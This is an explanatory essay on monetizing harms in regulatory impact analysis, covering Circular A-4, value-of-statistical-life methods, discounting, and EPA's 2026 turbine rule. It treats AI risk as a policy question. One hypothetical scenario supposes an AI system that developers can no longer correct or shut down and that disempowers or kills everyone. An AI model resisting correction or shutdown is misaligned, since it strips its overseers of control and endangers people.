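# Should catastrophic and ethical harms from AI be given dollar values in regulatory impact analysis?

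## What does it mean to monetize a harm in a regulatory impact analysis?

In a regulatory impact analysis, a government sets out the expected effects of a proposed rule and its alternatives, including leaving things as they are. Its core is usually a cost-benefit analysis, which compares the options by the sum of their gains and losses, expressed in money as far as possible. Monetizing a harm means giving it a monetary value so that an analyst can add it to the other effects. Governments have done this for decades with car crashes, asthma attacks and hours lost to paperwork. Rules on artificial intelligence raise the question of whether to do the same with mass death, human extinction and rights violations.

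### Who has to write an analysis, and who checks it

In the United States the duty comes mostly from presidential executive orders. Ronald Reagan's Executive Order 12291 of 1981 required a regulation's benefits to outweigh its costs. Bill Clinton replaced it in 1993 with Executive Order 12866, which is still in force and sets a looser standard. *Circular No. A-4* (2023), guidance from the White House Office of Management and Budget, quotes the order's requirement that an agency make "a reasoned determination that the benefits of the intended regulation justify its costs". An agency can make that determination without measuring benefits and costs on one scale, as it would have to do to show that benefits outweigh costs, and the order expressly includes effects that are "difficult to quantify, but nevertheless essential to consider". Barack Obama's Executive Order 13563 of 2011 kept this structure.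 It requires agencies to quantify benefits and costs with the best available techniques and allows them to consider equity, human dignity and fairness as well.

Before publishing a rule, an agency sends the draft and its analysis to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). OIRA's staff check the numbers, collect objections from other agencies and settle disputes between them. Graham and Noe (2026), in *Durable Changes in White House Regulatory Review*, put that staff at forty to sixty people since 1990, so the agency proposing the rule does most of the calculations. Since February 2025, the review has also covered regulators that were previously exempt, such as the Federal Trade Commission (OMB, *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215*, 2025).

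Only larger rules need a full analysis. OIRA's *Executive Order Submissions Under Review* (2026) defines these as rules that would have an annual effect on the economy of $100 million or more, or would materially harm such things as jobs, the environment or public safety. Joe Biden raised the dollar threshold to $200 million in April 2023, and Donald Trump returned it to $100 million in January 2025. *The Regulatory Costberg is melting* (2026), from the free-market think tank CEI, counts 345 such rules in the government's pipeline. Greg Leiserson and Kathleen Bryant of the Tax Law Center argue that tax and benefit rules should be exempt because the analysis often gives no useful guidance on them, as Speck (2026) reports in *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates*.

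Courts also press agencies to consider costs. In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the Supreme Court held that an agency with a mandate to regulate where "appropriate" must give at least some attention to cost, but it did not require a formal analysis with a dollar value on every effect. Graham and Noe expect the courts to go further. They think the 2024 *Loper Bright* decision, which ended judges' deference to agencies on ambiguous statutes, makes cost-benefit analysis a practical necessity for a rule to survive in court. This is a forecast by two former OIRA officials who helped build the system, and they admit they may be biased. A few statutes, however, such as the Delaney Clause on cancer-causing food additives, forbid agencies to weigh costs at all.

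British departments also write impact assessments, under the Treasury's appraisal manual, the Green Book. In the European Union, the Commission assesses its own legislative proposals, so the analysis comes before the statute, whereas the American orders bind agencies but not Congress. The Commission's guidelines also leave more room for methods other than calculating a single sum, such as scoring each option against several criteria.

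### Describing, quantifying, monetizing

People who argue about "putting a number on" a harm often confuse two different operations, and much of the dispute over AI depends on the difference between them.

A rule might aim to stop attackers from using AI systems to shut down hospital computers. Describing the harm means saying how it happens and whom it hurts: ambulances turn away, surgeons postpone operations, and some patients die who would have lived. Quantifying it means stating the rule's effect in the harm's own units, say 300 fewer days of hospital shutdown a year and eight fewer deaths. Monetizing it means multiplying those numbers by a dollar value per unit. OIRA asks agencies, in its 2011 primer *Regulatory Impact Analysis*, to sort every effect into those they can monetize, those they can quantify but not monetize, and those they cannot quantify.

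The figure of eight deaths comes from comparing the baseline, which is the agency's best guess at the world without the rule, with the same world under the rule. To make that comparison, an analyst needs to know how often attacks would happen without the rule and what share of them the rule would prevent. An analyst can get both numbers from past records for a familiar hazard, but may have neither for a new technology.

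An analyst can therefore be missing either the number of harms or the dollar value of each one. US agencies already use a value of a statistical life, the sum a large group would pay for small risk reductions that together prevent one expected death. They could apply it to an epidemic that someone started with an AI system's help if they could estimate how many deaths to expect. By contrast, an auditor can establish that hiring software rejected 4,000 applicants because of their race, but the agency has no accepted figure for what that wrong is worth. People may say of both harms that they can't put a number on them, but better forecasting would help only with the epidemic.

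### Where the prices come from

Economists value an effect by what it is worth to the people who experience it. Willingness to pay is the most a person would give up to obtain a benefit or avoid a harm. Willingness to accept is the least that person would take as compensation for going without the benefit or bearing the harm. The two amounts should be close for small and replaceable things. When the harm is grave, the gap between them can grow without limit, because a person's wealth limits what they can pay but not what they would demand in compensation. Someone with $50,000 can pay at most $50,000 to escape certain death, but might refuse any sum to accept it.

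Whether to use willingness to pay or willingness to accept depends on who holds the right to begin with. If a company is entitled to release a risky model, the public has to buy safety, so the analyst uses what people would pay to avoid the risk. If people are entitled not to bear the risk, the company has to buy their consent, so the analyst uses what they would accept to bear it. Deciding who holds the right is partly a legal choice and partly a moral one, and the analyst makes it before calculating anything.

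Subtracting the costs from the benefits gives a rule's net benefits. If these are positive, the rule passes a test that economists call the Kaldor–Hicks principle, meaning that the winners could in principle repay the losers in full and still come out ahead. Suppose a rule is worth $100 million to patients and costs software firms $60 million. The patients could pay the firms $70 million, and both groups would be better off. The test doesn't require this payment, and it usually isn't made.

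Cordes (2026) points out in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* that the test counts a dollar the same whoever gains or loses it. A harm to people with little money therefore registers as small if they could pay little to avoid it. The test also relies on a hypothetical payment to the loser, which a dead person cannot receive. Agencies avoid this problem by valuing small risks in advance, while everyone is alive to be asked. That works tolerably for a one-in-100,000 chance of a fatal crash, but it is much less clear what it would mean for a risk that falls on everyone at once, including people not yet born.

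Finally, a discount rate *r* reduces the value of future costs and benefits for each year of delay, so a benefit *B* that arrives in *t* years is worth *B* / (1 + *r*)^*t* today. Over long periods, the choice of *r* affects the result more than almost anything else. Preventing $1 billion of damage fifty years from now is worth about $34 million today at 7 percent, $228 million at 3 percent and $372 million at 2 percent.

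There are two main ways to choose the discount rate. OMB has traditionally based it on returns in private markets. The British government uses the Ramsey formula, *r* = ρ + η*g*, where ρ is the rate at which people prefer the present simply because it is sooner, *g* is economic growth, and η measures how fast an additional pound loses value as people get richer. Cordes gives the British values as ρ = 1.5 percent, *g* = 2 percent and η = 1, which yields a rate of 3.5 percent.

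### Circular A-4, twice replaced

The orders leave the method to Circular A-4, guidance that OMB issued on September 17, 2003. *OMB's Circular No. A-4, New Guidelines for the Conduct of Regulatory Analysis*, a memorandum Graham wrote as head of OIRA, says the circular took effect in January 2004 for proposed rules and January 2005 for final ones. The circular then remained in effect for twenty years. Agencies had to report results at discount rates of both 3 and 7 percent because economists did not agree on a single rate.

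OMB published a draft revision of Circular A-4 in April 2023 and the final text that November. The new default discount rate was 2 percent. Graham and Noe report that most of the peer reviewers had preferred more than one rate, to avoid false precision. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (Febrizio, Hay and Xie, 2025) lists the other large changes. Agencies could weight benefits and costs by income, with an elasticity of 1.4. At that elasticity, a dollar to a household on half the median income counts about 2.6 times as much as a dollar to a household at the median. Cordes, one of the reviewers, objected that such weights combine efficiency and fairness in one figure and wanted agencies to report the two separately. The revision also asked analysts to consult affected people about a rule's effects on dignity.

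The 2023 text also let agencies take a global view in some cases. Under the 2003 text, agencies focus on effects on US citizens and residents and report effects abroad separately (Hay and Xie, 2023). This focus hardly matters for a workplace safety rule. But US residents are about 4 percent of the world's population, so for a rule against a worldwide epidemic it could shrink the main benefit estimate by a factor of more than twenty.

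The revision of Circular A-4 applied to proposed rules from March 2024 and to most final rules from January 1, 2025. Trump ordered its repeal on January 31, 2025. OMB dates the memorandum that withdrew it and reinstated the 2003 text to February 12, about six weeks after the revision took effect for those final rules. The 2003 text is still current. OMB's list of memoranda, which runs to late June 2026, has no later one on Circular A-4, and in March 2026 Graham and Noe still wrote of the next version as a future one.

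The wording may not matter much. *Guidance Is Not Enough* identifies the barriers that keep agencies from following best practice as a major concern in its own right. A survey by Jonathan Masur and Eric Posner, which Graham and Noe cite, supports this. It found that two of the 106 major rules that agencies issued from 2010 to 2013 had fully quantified costs and benefits. Agencies routinely left benefits unquantified long before anyone proposed a rule on AI.

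### A $2 billion rule

The AI harms in dispute are of two kinds, catastrophic and ethical. Catastrophic harms are far larger than those of ordinary accidents, ranging from mass casualties to human extinction. A small group might use an AI system to design and release a pathogen that kills millions of people, or developers might build a system they can no longer correct or shut down, which then disempowers or kills everyone. An ethical harm is a wrong done to someone, whether or not it also costs money. Examples include hiring software that marks down applicants because of their race and a service that lets a stalker identify a stranger from a photograph.

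Now imagine a federal safety rule that costs frontier AI developers, the few companies that train the most capable models, $2 billion a year. They must test each new model before release for its usefulness to weapon-makers and for resistance to human control, guard the model files against theft, check for biased decisions, block the identification of strangers, and pay outside auditors. At twenty times the $100 million threshold the rule plainly needs a full analysis. The cost side is comparatively simple, since most of it is salaries, computing time and fees. (If testing also held up a useful medical product, the loss to patients would come on top. OIRA's primer has a name for that, a countervailing risk.) The benefit side looks like this:

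| Benefit of the rule | Counting it | Pricing it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer thefts of model files and customer data | Past breaches give a rate | Repair bills and fraud losses are already in dollars | Easy |
| Fewer AI-assisted attacks on hospitals and power grids | Past shutdowns are on record; the share the rule would stop is a guess | Standard values exist for lost power and for deaths | Hard to count, easy to price |
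| Lower chance of an engineered epidemic | Models can estimate deaths per outbreak; nobody has a firm yearly probability | A standard value per death exists, but it comes from small, everyday risks | Hard |
| Lower chance of permanent loss of control, up to extinction | Experts' estimates lie very far apart | No agreed value for humanity's future | Hard and contested |
| Fewer applicants rejected because of race | Audits can count them | Lost wages have a price; whether the wrong itself should have one is in dispute | Part easy, part contested |
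| Fewer people identified by strangers | Usage logs can give a rough count | Surveys can ask what people would pay; whether the answer measures the harm is in dispute | Contested |

Suppose the agency enters only the benefit values it can defend, and these total $300 million a year. The monetized net benefit is then minus $1.7 billion, but the table has no figure for the epidemic or the loss of control, the main reasons for the rule. Executive Order 12866 would still allow the agency to go ahead if it could explain why the unpriced benefits justify the difference. It could support that explanation with a break-even analysis, calculating how far the rule would have to reduce the risk of catastrophe to make up the $1.7 billion.

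## How do governments put a dollar figure on a death?

The imagined AI rule falls $1.7 billion a year short of breaking even. US agencies currently put the value of a statistical life (VSL) at about $14 million, so the rule would make up the difference if it prevented about 120 deaths a year.

Suppose 100,000 people each face a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying from a hazard next year, and each would pay $130 to remove it. On average, the hazard would kill one of them. Together they would pay 100,000 × $130, or $13 million, to prevent that one expected death, so the value of a statistical life (VSL) is $13 million. Dividing one person's $130 by the 1 in 100,000 risk gives the same answer. The life is called "statistical" because nobody knows in advance which person would die.

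An agency then multiplies the VSL by the number of deaths it expects a rule to prevent. The Australian government's Office of Impact Analysis, in *Value of statistical life* (2026), works through an example of a workplace safety rule that prevents 24 deaths over nine years and costs industry A$24 million. With each death valued at A$5.87 million and a 7 percent discount rate, the net benefit is A$85.7 million. The office advises officials to test this kind of result by varying the number of deaths and the compliance costs while keeping the VSL fixed.

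### Wage studies and surveys

Most of the evidence comes from wages. Economists compare workers whose jobs carry different risks of death, controlling for other things that affect wages, such as education and experience. If workers who face an extra 4 in 100,000 risk of death each year earn $520 a year more than otherwise similar workers, each extra 1 in 100,000 of risk costs the employer $130, and the VSL is again $13 million.

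The comparison works only if workers know the risks and could have taken a safer job. People who mind danger least tend to take the dangerous jobs, so their pay may understate what everyone else would want for the same risk. The risk figures can also be inaccurate. A researcher who gives every worker an industry's average death rate assigns a construction firm's bookkeeper the same risk as its roofers. EPA's *Mortality Risk Valuation Estimates* (2024), an appendix to the environmental agency's guidelines, warns of "considerable measurement error" in the older studies.

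W. Kip Viscusi, an economist at Vanderbilt University, has produced many of the standard estimates. In *Viscusi Circular A-4 Peer Review Comments and Guidance for Future Revisions* (2025), he recommends that agencies use only wage studies based on the Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' count of deaths at work. He reports that journals' preference for striking results may have inflated estimates from the older risk data by 70 to 80 percent.

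In surveys, researchers ask people what they would pay for a given reduction in risk. They can ask about risks that wage studies cannot isolate, such as cancer or an epidemic, but respondents don't have to pay what they say they would. The Office of Impact Analysis cites evidence that people state higher amounts in surveys than they spend when shopping. Many respondents also struggle with tiny probabilities and offer about the same amount for one risk reduction as for another twice as large. Viscusi considers selective publication so common among these surveys that agencies should not use them to value fatal accidents.

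The 26 estimates behind EPA's figure range from $1.3 million to $30.2 million in 2022 dollars, with a mean of $10.7 million and a standard deviation of $7.2 million. The five survey estimates average about $6.2 million and the 21 wage estimates about $11.7 million, although the warnings about surveys would lead one to expect the survey average to be higher.

Hubbell and Krupnick (*How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, 2026) argue that the uncertainty is acceptable for policy, citing decades of expert review and a recent OECD survey of 277 studies from 49 countries. Both have spent their careers on this kind of valuation, so they have an interest in the answer. Still, they are right about most rules. A twofold error matters when benefits and costs are close, but hardly at all when one is ten times the other.

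### The current figures

The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) has included a new value since March 20, 2026. *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026) gives an almost identical value for the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). Britain publishes costs for road accidents. The figure below, from the government's *Valuation of road accidents and casualties*, is an old value for a fatal accident, which may involve more than one casualty.

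| Body | Value | Prices of | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Department of Transportation | $14.2 million | 2025 | Wage studies using the census of workplace deaths |
| HHS (Kearsley) | $14.1 million (range $6.6–21.5 million) | 2025 | A literature review from 2016 |
| EPA | $10.7 million | 2022 | 26 estimates published 1974–1991 |
| Australia (Office of Impact Analysis) | A$5.9 million | 2025 | A literature review from 2007 |
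| Britain, per fatal road accident | £1.92 million | 2012 | A 1990s survey, plus lost output and other costs |

Part of the gap between the American figures is inflation. The Department of Transportation's value for 2022 was $12.5 million, only $1.8 million above EPA's. The rest comes from the choice of studies and from what each agency did to them afterwards. The Department of Transportation and HHS have raised their values with real incomes as well as prices, by about 55 percent since 2012 and 2013 respectively, while EPA has updated its central estimate only for inflation. (In January 2026 EPA stopped applying any value to deaths from fine particles and ozone.)

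Australia's figure is worth roughly US$4 million. Americans are richer than Australians, but not nearly three times as rich, so income explains little of the difference. The Australian government still uses the A$3.5 million that the economist Peter Abelson recommended in 2007, raised in line with wages, and acknowledges in its guidance that the estimate is dated. The human cost in the British figure is based on a 1999 study of willingness to pay, according to *Improving Our Understanding of Cost of Injuries on the Road*, a review by the transport research company TRL. According to Transport Scotland, British officials add lost output and medical costs, and for each collision the costs of vehicle damage, police and insurance administration. An analyst in Washington would therefore value a rule that prevents 100 deaths at about $1.4 billion, while an analyst in Canberra would value it at $400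 million, even if the people it saves would pay similar sums for their safety.

### From lost earnings to willingness to pay

Counting lost output is left over from an older method. Until the 1980s, officials who put a price on death usually added up the wages the person would have earned and the medical bills. By this measure, a retired person's death costs almost nothing, and a worker's death costs no more than an employer would have paid for the work. This leaves out the value people place on being alive. Economists had argued since the 1960s that agencies should instead measure what people would give up for safety.

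A dispute inside the Reagan administration helped settle the matter. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) wanted companies to label hazardous chemicals and train the workers who handled them. It used lost earnings to value the deaths the rule would prevent, and OMB rejected the rule because the costs exceeded the benefits. OSHA appealed to Vice President George H. W. Bush, who led the administration's task force on regulatory relief. Viscusi then redid the analysis with values from wage studies. The estimated benefits rose about tenfold, exceeding the costs, and OSHA issued the rule in November 1983.

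Here the VSL replaced a much lower price on a death and saved a safety rule under an administration that wanted fewer such rules, even though people often accuse the VSL of cheapening life. The case is less useful for deciding whether to price deaths at all, since both sides were already doing so.

Other agencies adopted the method unevenly. EPA's *Mortality Risk Valuation* reports that few of the agency's analyses put benefits in dollars before the mid-1980s. The agency's first guidance, in 1983, gave a range of $0.7 million to $12.9 million in 2001 dollars. The Department of Transportation set its first departmental value, $2.5 million, in 1993, according to a 2008 memorandum, *Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life in Departmental Analyses*. In 2008 it raised the value to $5.8 million based on newer research, according to the department's *Treatment of the Value of Preventing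 Fatalities and Injuries* (2011).

OMB never required agencies to use the same figure. Its 2003 Circular A-4 cites studies with values from $1 million to $10 million per statistical life and leaves the choice to agencies, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *How Agencies Monetize "Statistical Lives" Expected to Be Saved By Regulations*. From 2004 to 2008, EPA's air office used a lower value than the rest of the agency, without sending it to the agency's science advisers for review. EPA then went back to the higher value.

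### Older people and children

Air pollution kills mostly older people, so the value placed on their deaths largely determines the estimated benefits of a clean air rule. In 2003 EPA analysed Clear Skies, George W. Bush's plan to cut pollution from power plants. An alternative estimate in that analysis valued older people's deaths about 37 percent below those of younger adults, because older people had fewer years left to lose. Critics called this the "senior death discount", and EPA dropped it after a public outcry. Thomas Kniesner and Viscusi, whom the Consumer Product Safety Commission quotes in its *Withdrawal of Final Guidance for Estimating Value per Statistical Life* (2026), write that agencies have since "steered clear of devaluing the lives of senior citizens". The 2003 Circular A-4 also tells agencies not to vary the VSL by age.

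The evidence for an age discount was weak. Older people have fewer years left, but they may value each one more, and they may have savings and little else to spend them on. EPA concludes that theory can't establish whether the value of a statistical life (VSL) rises or falls with age without strong assumptions. Several wage studies, including Viscusi's, show the VSL rising until middle age and then falling. One survey found people over 70 willing to pay 20 percent less than younger respondents, but the difference was not statistically significant.

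A second way to account for age is to value each year of life. HHS divides its $14.1 million by the 23.1 years that a 40-year-old can expect to live, after discounting future years at 3 percent, and gets about $611,000 a year. It uses this figure when a rule changes life expectancy by a number of years. If HHS applied it to every death, an older person with ten discounted years left would count for $6.1 million, a steeper discount than the one that caused the outcry.

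In 2024 the Consumer Product Safety Commission tried the opposite adjustment, telling its analysts to test their results with a value of $26 million for people under 18, twice the adult figure. It withdrew the guidance in February 2026, objecting that the evidence came from four surveys, including surveys of parents in Milan and Orlando. It also objected that a person's value would halve on their eighteenth birthday and that the agency would appear to be inflating benefits to justify rules it wanted. The last objection applies to any adjustment an agency makes for the people its own rules protect, and it is probably the best practical argument for a single value.

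### Rich and poor

Rich people will pay more than poor people to avoid the same risk. Valuing deaths strictly by willingness to pay would therefore put a higher value on the deaths of the rich, but US agencies refuse to make this distinction among Americans and use a single average value. Viscusi defends the single value as fair, while acknowledging that the value of a statistical life (VSL) varies between people. Viscusi and Kniesner calculated that the average VSL is 1.9 times the value implied by income for a worker at the tenth percentile of income, 1.3 times for the median Hispanic worker, and 1.2 times for the median Black worker. They assumed that the VSL rises in proportion to income, but most of the estimates Viscusi cites show a weaker relationship, which would make these gaps smaller.

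Viscusi also concludes from the gaps that the single value already redistributes towards the poor, and that the income weights in the 2023 version of Circular A-4 would therefore have counted the same concern twice.

Whether poor people gain from this depends on who pays for the rule. Suppose a rule removes a 1 in 100,000 risk of death and raises every household's bills by $100 per person. At the Department of Transportation's value, the protection is worth $142 a person, so the rule passes. But a worker at the tenth percentile would pay only about $75 for it, so by their own valuation they lose about $25. If shareholders or richer taxpayers pay instead, the same worker gets about $75 worth of safety for free. Economists who favour separate values are thinking of the case where households pay.

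But separate values would make it look efficient to put a dangerous plant in a poor district, or to let a plant there run with weaker safeguards. The people living nearby would bear the risk, while the savings could go to anyone. That seems worse than occasionally making poor households pay for more safety than they would choose, especially since the government can compensate them for higher bills.

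Agencies do not apply the principle consistently, however. They value future deaths more highly because they expect people to be richer. HHS's central figure rises from $14.1 million in 2026 to $15.6 million in 2035, not counting inflation. As Viscusi points out, EPA's 2022 analysis of climate damage used the American VSL for deaths in the United States but adjusted it for income elsewhere. If the VSL rises in proportion to income, a death in a country with a tenth of American income counts for a tenth as much as an American death. For a harm that could kill people everywhere, this adjustment could affect the total more than the difference between any two American agencies' values.

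### What the figure leaves out

A VSL applies to small reductions in the risk of death, not to saving a particular person from certain death. When miners are trapped underground, rescuers don't stop after spending $14 million per miner, and few people think they should. The term made people think of a mugger demanding their money or their life, so EPA tried in 2010 to replace it with "value of mortality risk reduction", but the old term remained in use.

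The figure is also the same however a person dies and whoever is responsible. A worker who falls from a roof and a passenger killed by a terrorist each count as one death at the same value, although the second death is also a grave wrong. This problem is separate from the objection that pricing lives is wrong in itself, because an analyst could accept the price as a measure of what safety is worth to people and still think that a killing matters in a way the price doesn't cover.

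Even people who care only about their own safety may fear some deaths more than others. EPA lists eight features of a risk that affect how people see it, including whether they chose it, whether they can control it, whether it is man-made and whether it is catastrophic. Researchers disagree about the size of these effects and even their direction. Viscusi and colleagues found that people would pay 20 percent more to avoid a fatal bladder cancer than an accidental death, and even more to avoid a fatal blood cancer. EPA's outside economists, the EEAC, nevertheless advised the agency to keep the wage-based value for cancer, because all but one member judged the evidence too weak to support most of the adjustments EPA had proposed.

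An epidemic engineered with an AI system's help differs from an ordinary workplace accident on most of those features. Nobody chooses to be exposed to it, and people can do little to protect themselves. An agency that uses its standard value assumes, without evidence, that these differences have no net effect on the value, though it may have no better assumption available.

### Why the method fails for large risks

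EPA says its rules typically reduce a person's annual risk of death by up to 1 in 1,000. In this range, the price per unit of risk stays roughly constant, so a person who pays $130 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk should pay about $13,000 to remove a 1 in 1,000 risk. For a 1 in 10 risk, the same arithmetic gives $1.3 million, which most people don't have.

A simple model shows where the arithmetic stops working. Suppose a person has wealth *w* of $1.3 million to spend over the rest of their life, and gets satisfaction equal to *w*^0.1 if alive and none if dead. The most they would pay to remove a risk *p* of dying is the sum *x* that solves (*w* − *x*)^0.1 = (1 − *p*) × *w*^0.1. The least they would accept to take on the same risk is the sum *y* that solves (1 − *p*) × (*w* + *y*)^0.1 = *w*^0.1. With an exponent of 0.1, this person's VSL is $13 million for tiny risks.

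| Risk of death | VSL × risk | Most they would pay to remove it | Least they would accept to bear it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $130 | $130 | $130 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $13,000 | $12,900 | $13,100 |
| 1 in 100 | $130,000 | $124,000 | $137,000 |
| 1 in 10 | $1.3 million | $847,000 | $2.4 million |
| 1 in 2 | $6.5 million | $1.299 million | $1.33 billion |

A different exponent would change the dollar amounts but not the pattern. For risks of death up to about 1 in 100, the VSL is a decent approximation of both what a person would pay to avoid the risk and what they would demand to accept it. At a risk of 1 in 2, it is five times what the person could pay and a tiny fraction of what they would demand.

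A catastrophic risk from AI might still be small for each person in any one year, well within the upper rows of the table, but the difficulty then is that everyone bears it together. Suppose each of 340 million Americans faces a 1 in 100,000 risk of dying this year. If the risks are independent, as with accidents at work, about 3,400 people die. If the risk is a single event that kills everybody, there is a 1 in 100,000 chance that the whole country dies, and otherwise nobody does. The expected number of deaths is 3,400 either way, so at $13 million per death, an analyst would value removing either risk at $44 billion.

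There is little reason to think that people would value avoiding a risk to their own life the same as avoiding an equal risk of a catastrophe that would also destroy their family and country. Most people would pay something to protect their children as well as themselves, and something more for their country to continue after them. A roofer who takes an extra $520 for a more dangerous job expects family, town and country to survive a fatal fall, so the extra pay doesn't measure what protecting all of them at once would be worth.

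## What happens when a serious harm is left without a number?

When an agency has no price it trusts for a harm, it can describe the harm in words and leave it out of the total. Critics say this treats the harm as zero, which is true of the total. But officials can also read the description, and Executive Order 12866 tells them to consider effects they can't quantify. Air pollution offers unusually good evidence on whether they do, because a US agency priced the same harm for decades and then stopped.

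### One rule, with and without a price

Gas turbines generate electricity and drive the compressors on pipelines. They emit nitrogen oxides (NOx), which help form ozone and fine particles in the air, and both can kill people. In November 2024, under Joe Biden, EPA proposed tighter NOx limits for new turbines. In January 2026, under Donald Trump, the agency issued a much weaker final rule.

EPA (2024) estimated the proposal's health benefits by multiplying the tons of NOx it would prevent by an average dollar value per ton. In 2032, for instance, the proposal would have cut emissions by 2,659 tons, and EPA valued the particle damage from each ton at $16,800 to $34,700 in 2019 prices. Adjusted for inflation, that comes to $53 million to $110 million for the year. EPA added $15 million to $120 million for ozone. Avoided deaths, priced with the value of a statistical life, made up 98 percent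 of the particle benefits.

EPA also put a dollar value on a harm that the proposal would cause. The proposal relied on a device that uses ammonia to break down NOx, and some of the ammonia escapes and forms particles.

| Effect, 2025–2032 | Proposal, 2024 | Final rule, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in NOx in the last year | 2,659 tons | 15 to 296 tons |
| Health benefit of less NOx | $200 million to $670 million | Described in words |
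| Health harm from more ammonia | $76 million to $160 million | Described in words |
| Cost to industry | In dollars | In dollars: a net saving of $34 million to $87 million |

(The 2024 health figures use a discount rate of 2 percent, and the 2026 saving uses 3 percent.)

The right-hand column comes from EPA's *Economic Impact Analysis for the New Source Performance Standards Review* (2026). In it, EPA explains that researchers have linked fine particles to asthma attacks, hospital admissions and early death, but it doesn't estimate how many people the rule would save or harm. EPA called this a decision to stop monetizing, but estimating deaths doesn't require giving them a dollar value.

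One part of the rule shows how large an omitted harm can be. EPA loosened the limit for a new type of large, efficient turbine that runs at no more than 45 percent of its capacity over a year. EPA estimates that each one saves its owner about $26 million over thirty years because it burns less fuel. It also emits about 117 more tons of NOx a year than the less efficient turbine it would replace. At the 2024 values, that pollution does $3 million to $10 million of harm a year, or roughly $58 million to $200 million over the thirty years at a 3 percent discount rate. Even the lower figure is more than twice the saving. But EPA's total includes only the $26 million, so it counts each turbine as a gain with no offsetting harm. The total also leaves out the benefit of lower carbon dioxide emissions from burning less fuel, which could narrow or close the gap between the harm and the saving.

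The missing values may have affected the decision as well as the total. EPA dropped most of the proposed requirements for the ammonia device, partly because of the ammonia it releases. In a petition asking EPA to reconsider, the Environmental Defense Fund (2026) and three other groups object that tons of ammonia and tons of NOx can't be compared without knowing what each does to health. Compared with the proposal, the final rule avoids 178 tons of ammonia in 2032 and allows at least 2,363 more tons of NOx. A ton of ammonia does five or six times as much particle damage as a ton of NOx, but at EPA's 2024 values, the extra NOx still does three to five times as much harm as the avoided ammonia would have done. EPA also cited the cost of the device, so it might have written the same rule with these figures, but it would have had a harder time using ammonia as a reason.

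### The argument from false precision

EPA said that dollar values had given the public a "false sense of precision". It argued that the evidence on health effects is weakest where the air is already fairly clean, which is now true of more and more of the country. It also argued that an average value per ton ignores where the pollution goes. A ton released upwind of a city does more harm than a ton released over empty land. The agency said it would resume monetizing once it was confident enough in its models, but gave no date.

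The 2024 estimate was rough. EPA had no per-ton values for turbines, so it borrowed the ones for industrial boilers. Using power plant values instead would have lowered the bottom of the range by 23 percent and raised the top by 11 percent. In an earlier test that EPA cited, the per-ton method's results for particles were within 30 percent of those from full air quality modelling in four scenarios and within 60 percent in a fifth, but methods of this kind did worse on NOx than on some other pollutants.

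The cost estimates were rough too, though EPA published them to three significant figures. EPA had no data on what better combustion controls would cost for smaller turbines, so it used the price of the ammonia device, even though it thought many of those turbines would not need one. It also had to guess that companies would build two to four of the efficient turbines every five years.

Hubbell and Krupnick, whose defence of pricing deaths was discussed earlier, wrote their paper in reply to this analysis, and they emphasize the double standard. EPA gave six lines to the uncertainty in its costs. A 2000 study by Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, which the Environmental Defense Fund cites, suggests that this uncertainty deserved more attention. Regulators had overestimated costs for half of the rules in the study and underestimated them for only three.

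Hubbell and Krupnick also deny that EPA used to hide its uncertainty. The agency's software produces a range for both the number of deaths and their dollar value. After the National Academies asked for better treatment of uncertainty in 2002, EPA surveyed experts on how strongly particles affect death rates and used their answers in dozens of analyses. Under EPA's guidelines, analysts should give a best estimate and a range.

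EPA suggested that pollution below the national standard might not count the same as pollution above it. Hubbell and Krupnick reply that the standard is a policy judgement about acceptable risk, and that expert panels have repeatedly found no level below which particles are harmless. They acknowledge that the size of the effect is less certain at low concentrations, but some studies find that each extra unit of pollution does more harm at those levels.

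EPA's last complaint was that reductions in particles and ozone had accounted for most of the benefits even of rules aimed at other pollutants. Hubbell and Krupnick think a benefit should count whether or not it was the rule's purpose. Congress imposed a speed limit of 55 miles per hour in 1974 to save fuel, and the limit also reduced deaths on the road. It would be strange to assess that law without counting the deaths it prevented.

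Their case is strong, but they don't answer EPA's best point, which is that per-ton averages are crude. That is a good reason to run the full air quality model or widen the range, but a poor reason to publish nothing, because a reader who sees a range of $200 million to $670 million is unlikely to think the figure is precise.

Axios' *The fallout from EPA's pollution shift* quotes an EPA spokesperson: "Not monetizing DOES NOT equal not considering or not valuing the human health impact." ABC News reported that EPA's administrator, Lee Zeldin, also said the agency would still consider lives saved. In an earlier written answer to the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee, he had described the value of a statistical life as EPA's normal method. But in the turbine analysis, the consideration consists of about three pages on how the pollutants damage the body. The same pages could appear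 unchanged in the analysis of a rule that prevented ten deaths or ten thousand, so readers can't tell how much weight, if any, EPA gave those deaths.

### Later rules and lawsuits

The change went beyond turbines. In an internal email from December 2025, EPA applied the same language to all new clean air rules, according to The New York Times' *E.P.A. to Stop Considering Lives Saved by Limiting Air Pollution* (2026). In February 2026, EPA repealed its 2024 amendments to the limits on mercury and other toxic metals from power plants. Among other things, the amendments had required continuous emissions monitoring (Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, 2026). In its analysis of the repeal, EPA listed heart attacks, strokes and lung cancer among the effects of particles but stated that it "did not quantify or monetize" any of them, as quoted in Inside Climate News' *Without Weighing Costs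 to Public Health, EPA Rolls Back Air Pollution Standards*. On November 30, 2026, the law professor Dan Farber complained in *Regulatory Blind Spots* that Trump's agencies "seem blind to key benefits" of the rules they are repealing.

Six groups sued over the turbine rule in the federal appeals court in Washington (NRDC, *Lawsuit Challenges New EPA Air Pollution Standards that Discount Human Life*, March 2026). The oil and gas industry is also challenging the rule (Bloomberg Law, *Environmental Groups, Fossil Fuel Sector Challenge EPA Air Rule*, 2026). The same court has combined two petitions against the repeal of the mercury rule (Mealey's, *Petitions Challenging EPA MATS Rule Repeal Consolidated In D.C. Appeals Court*, 2026).

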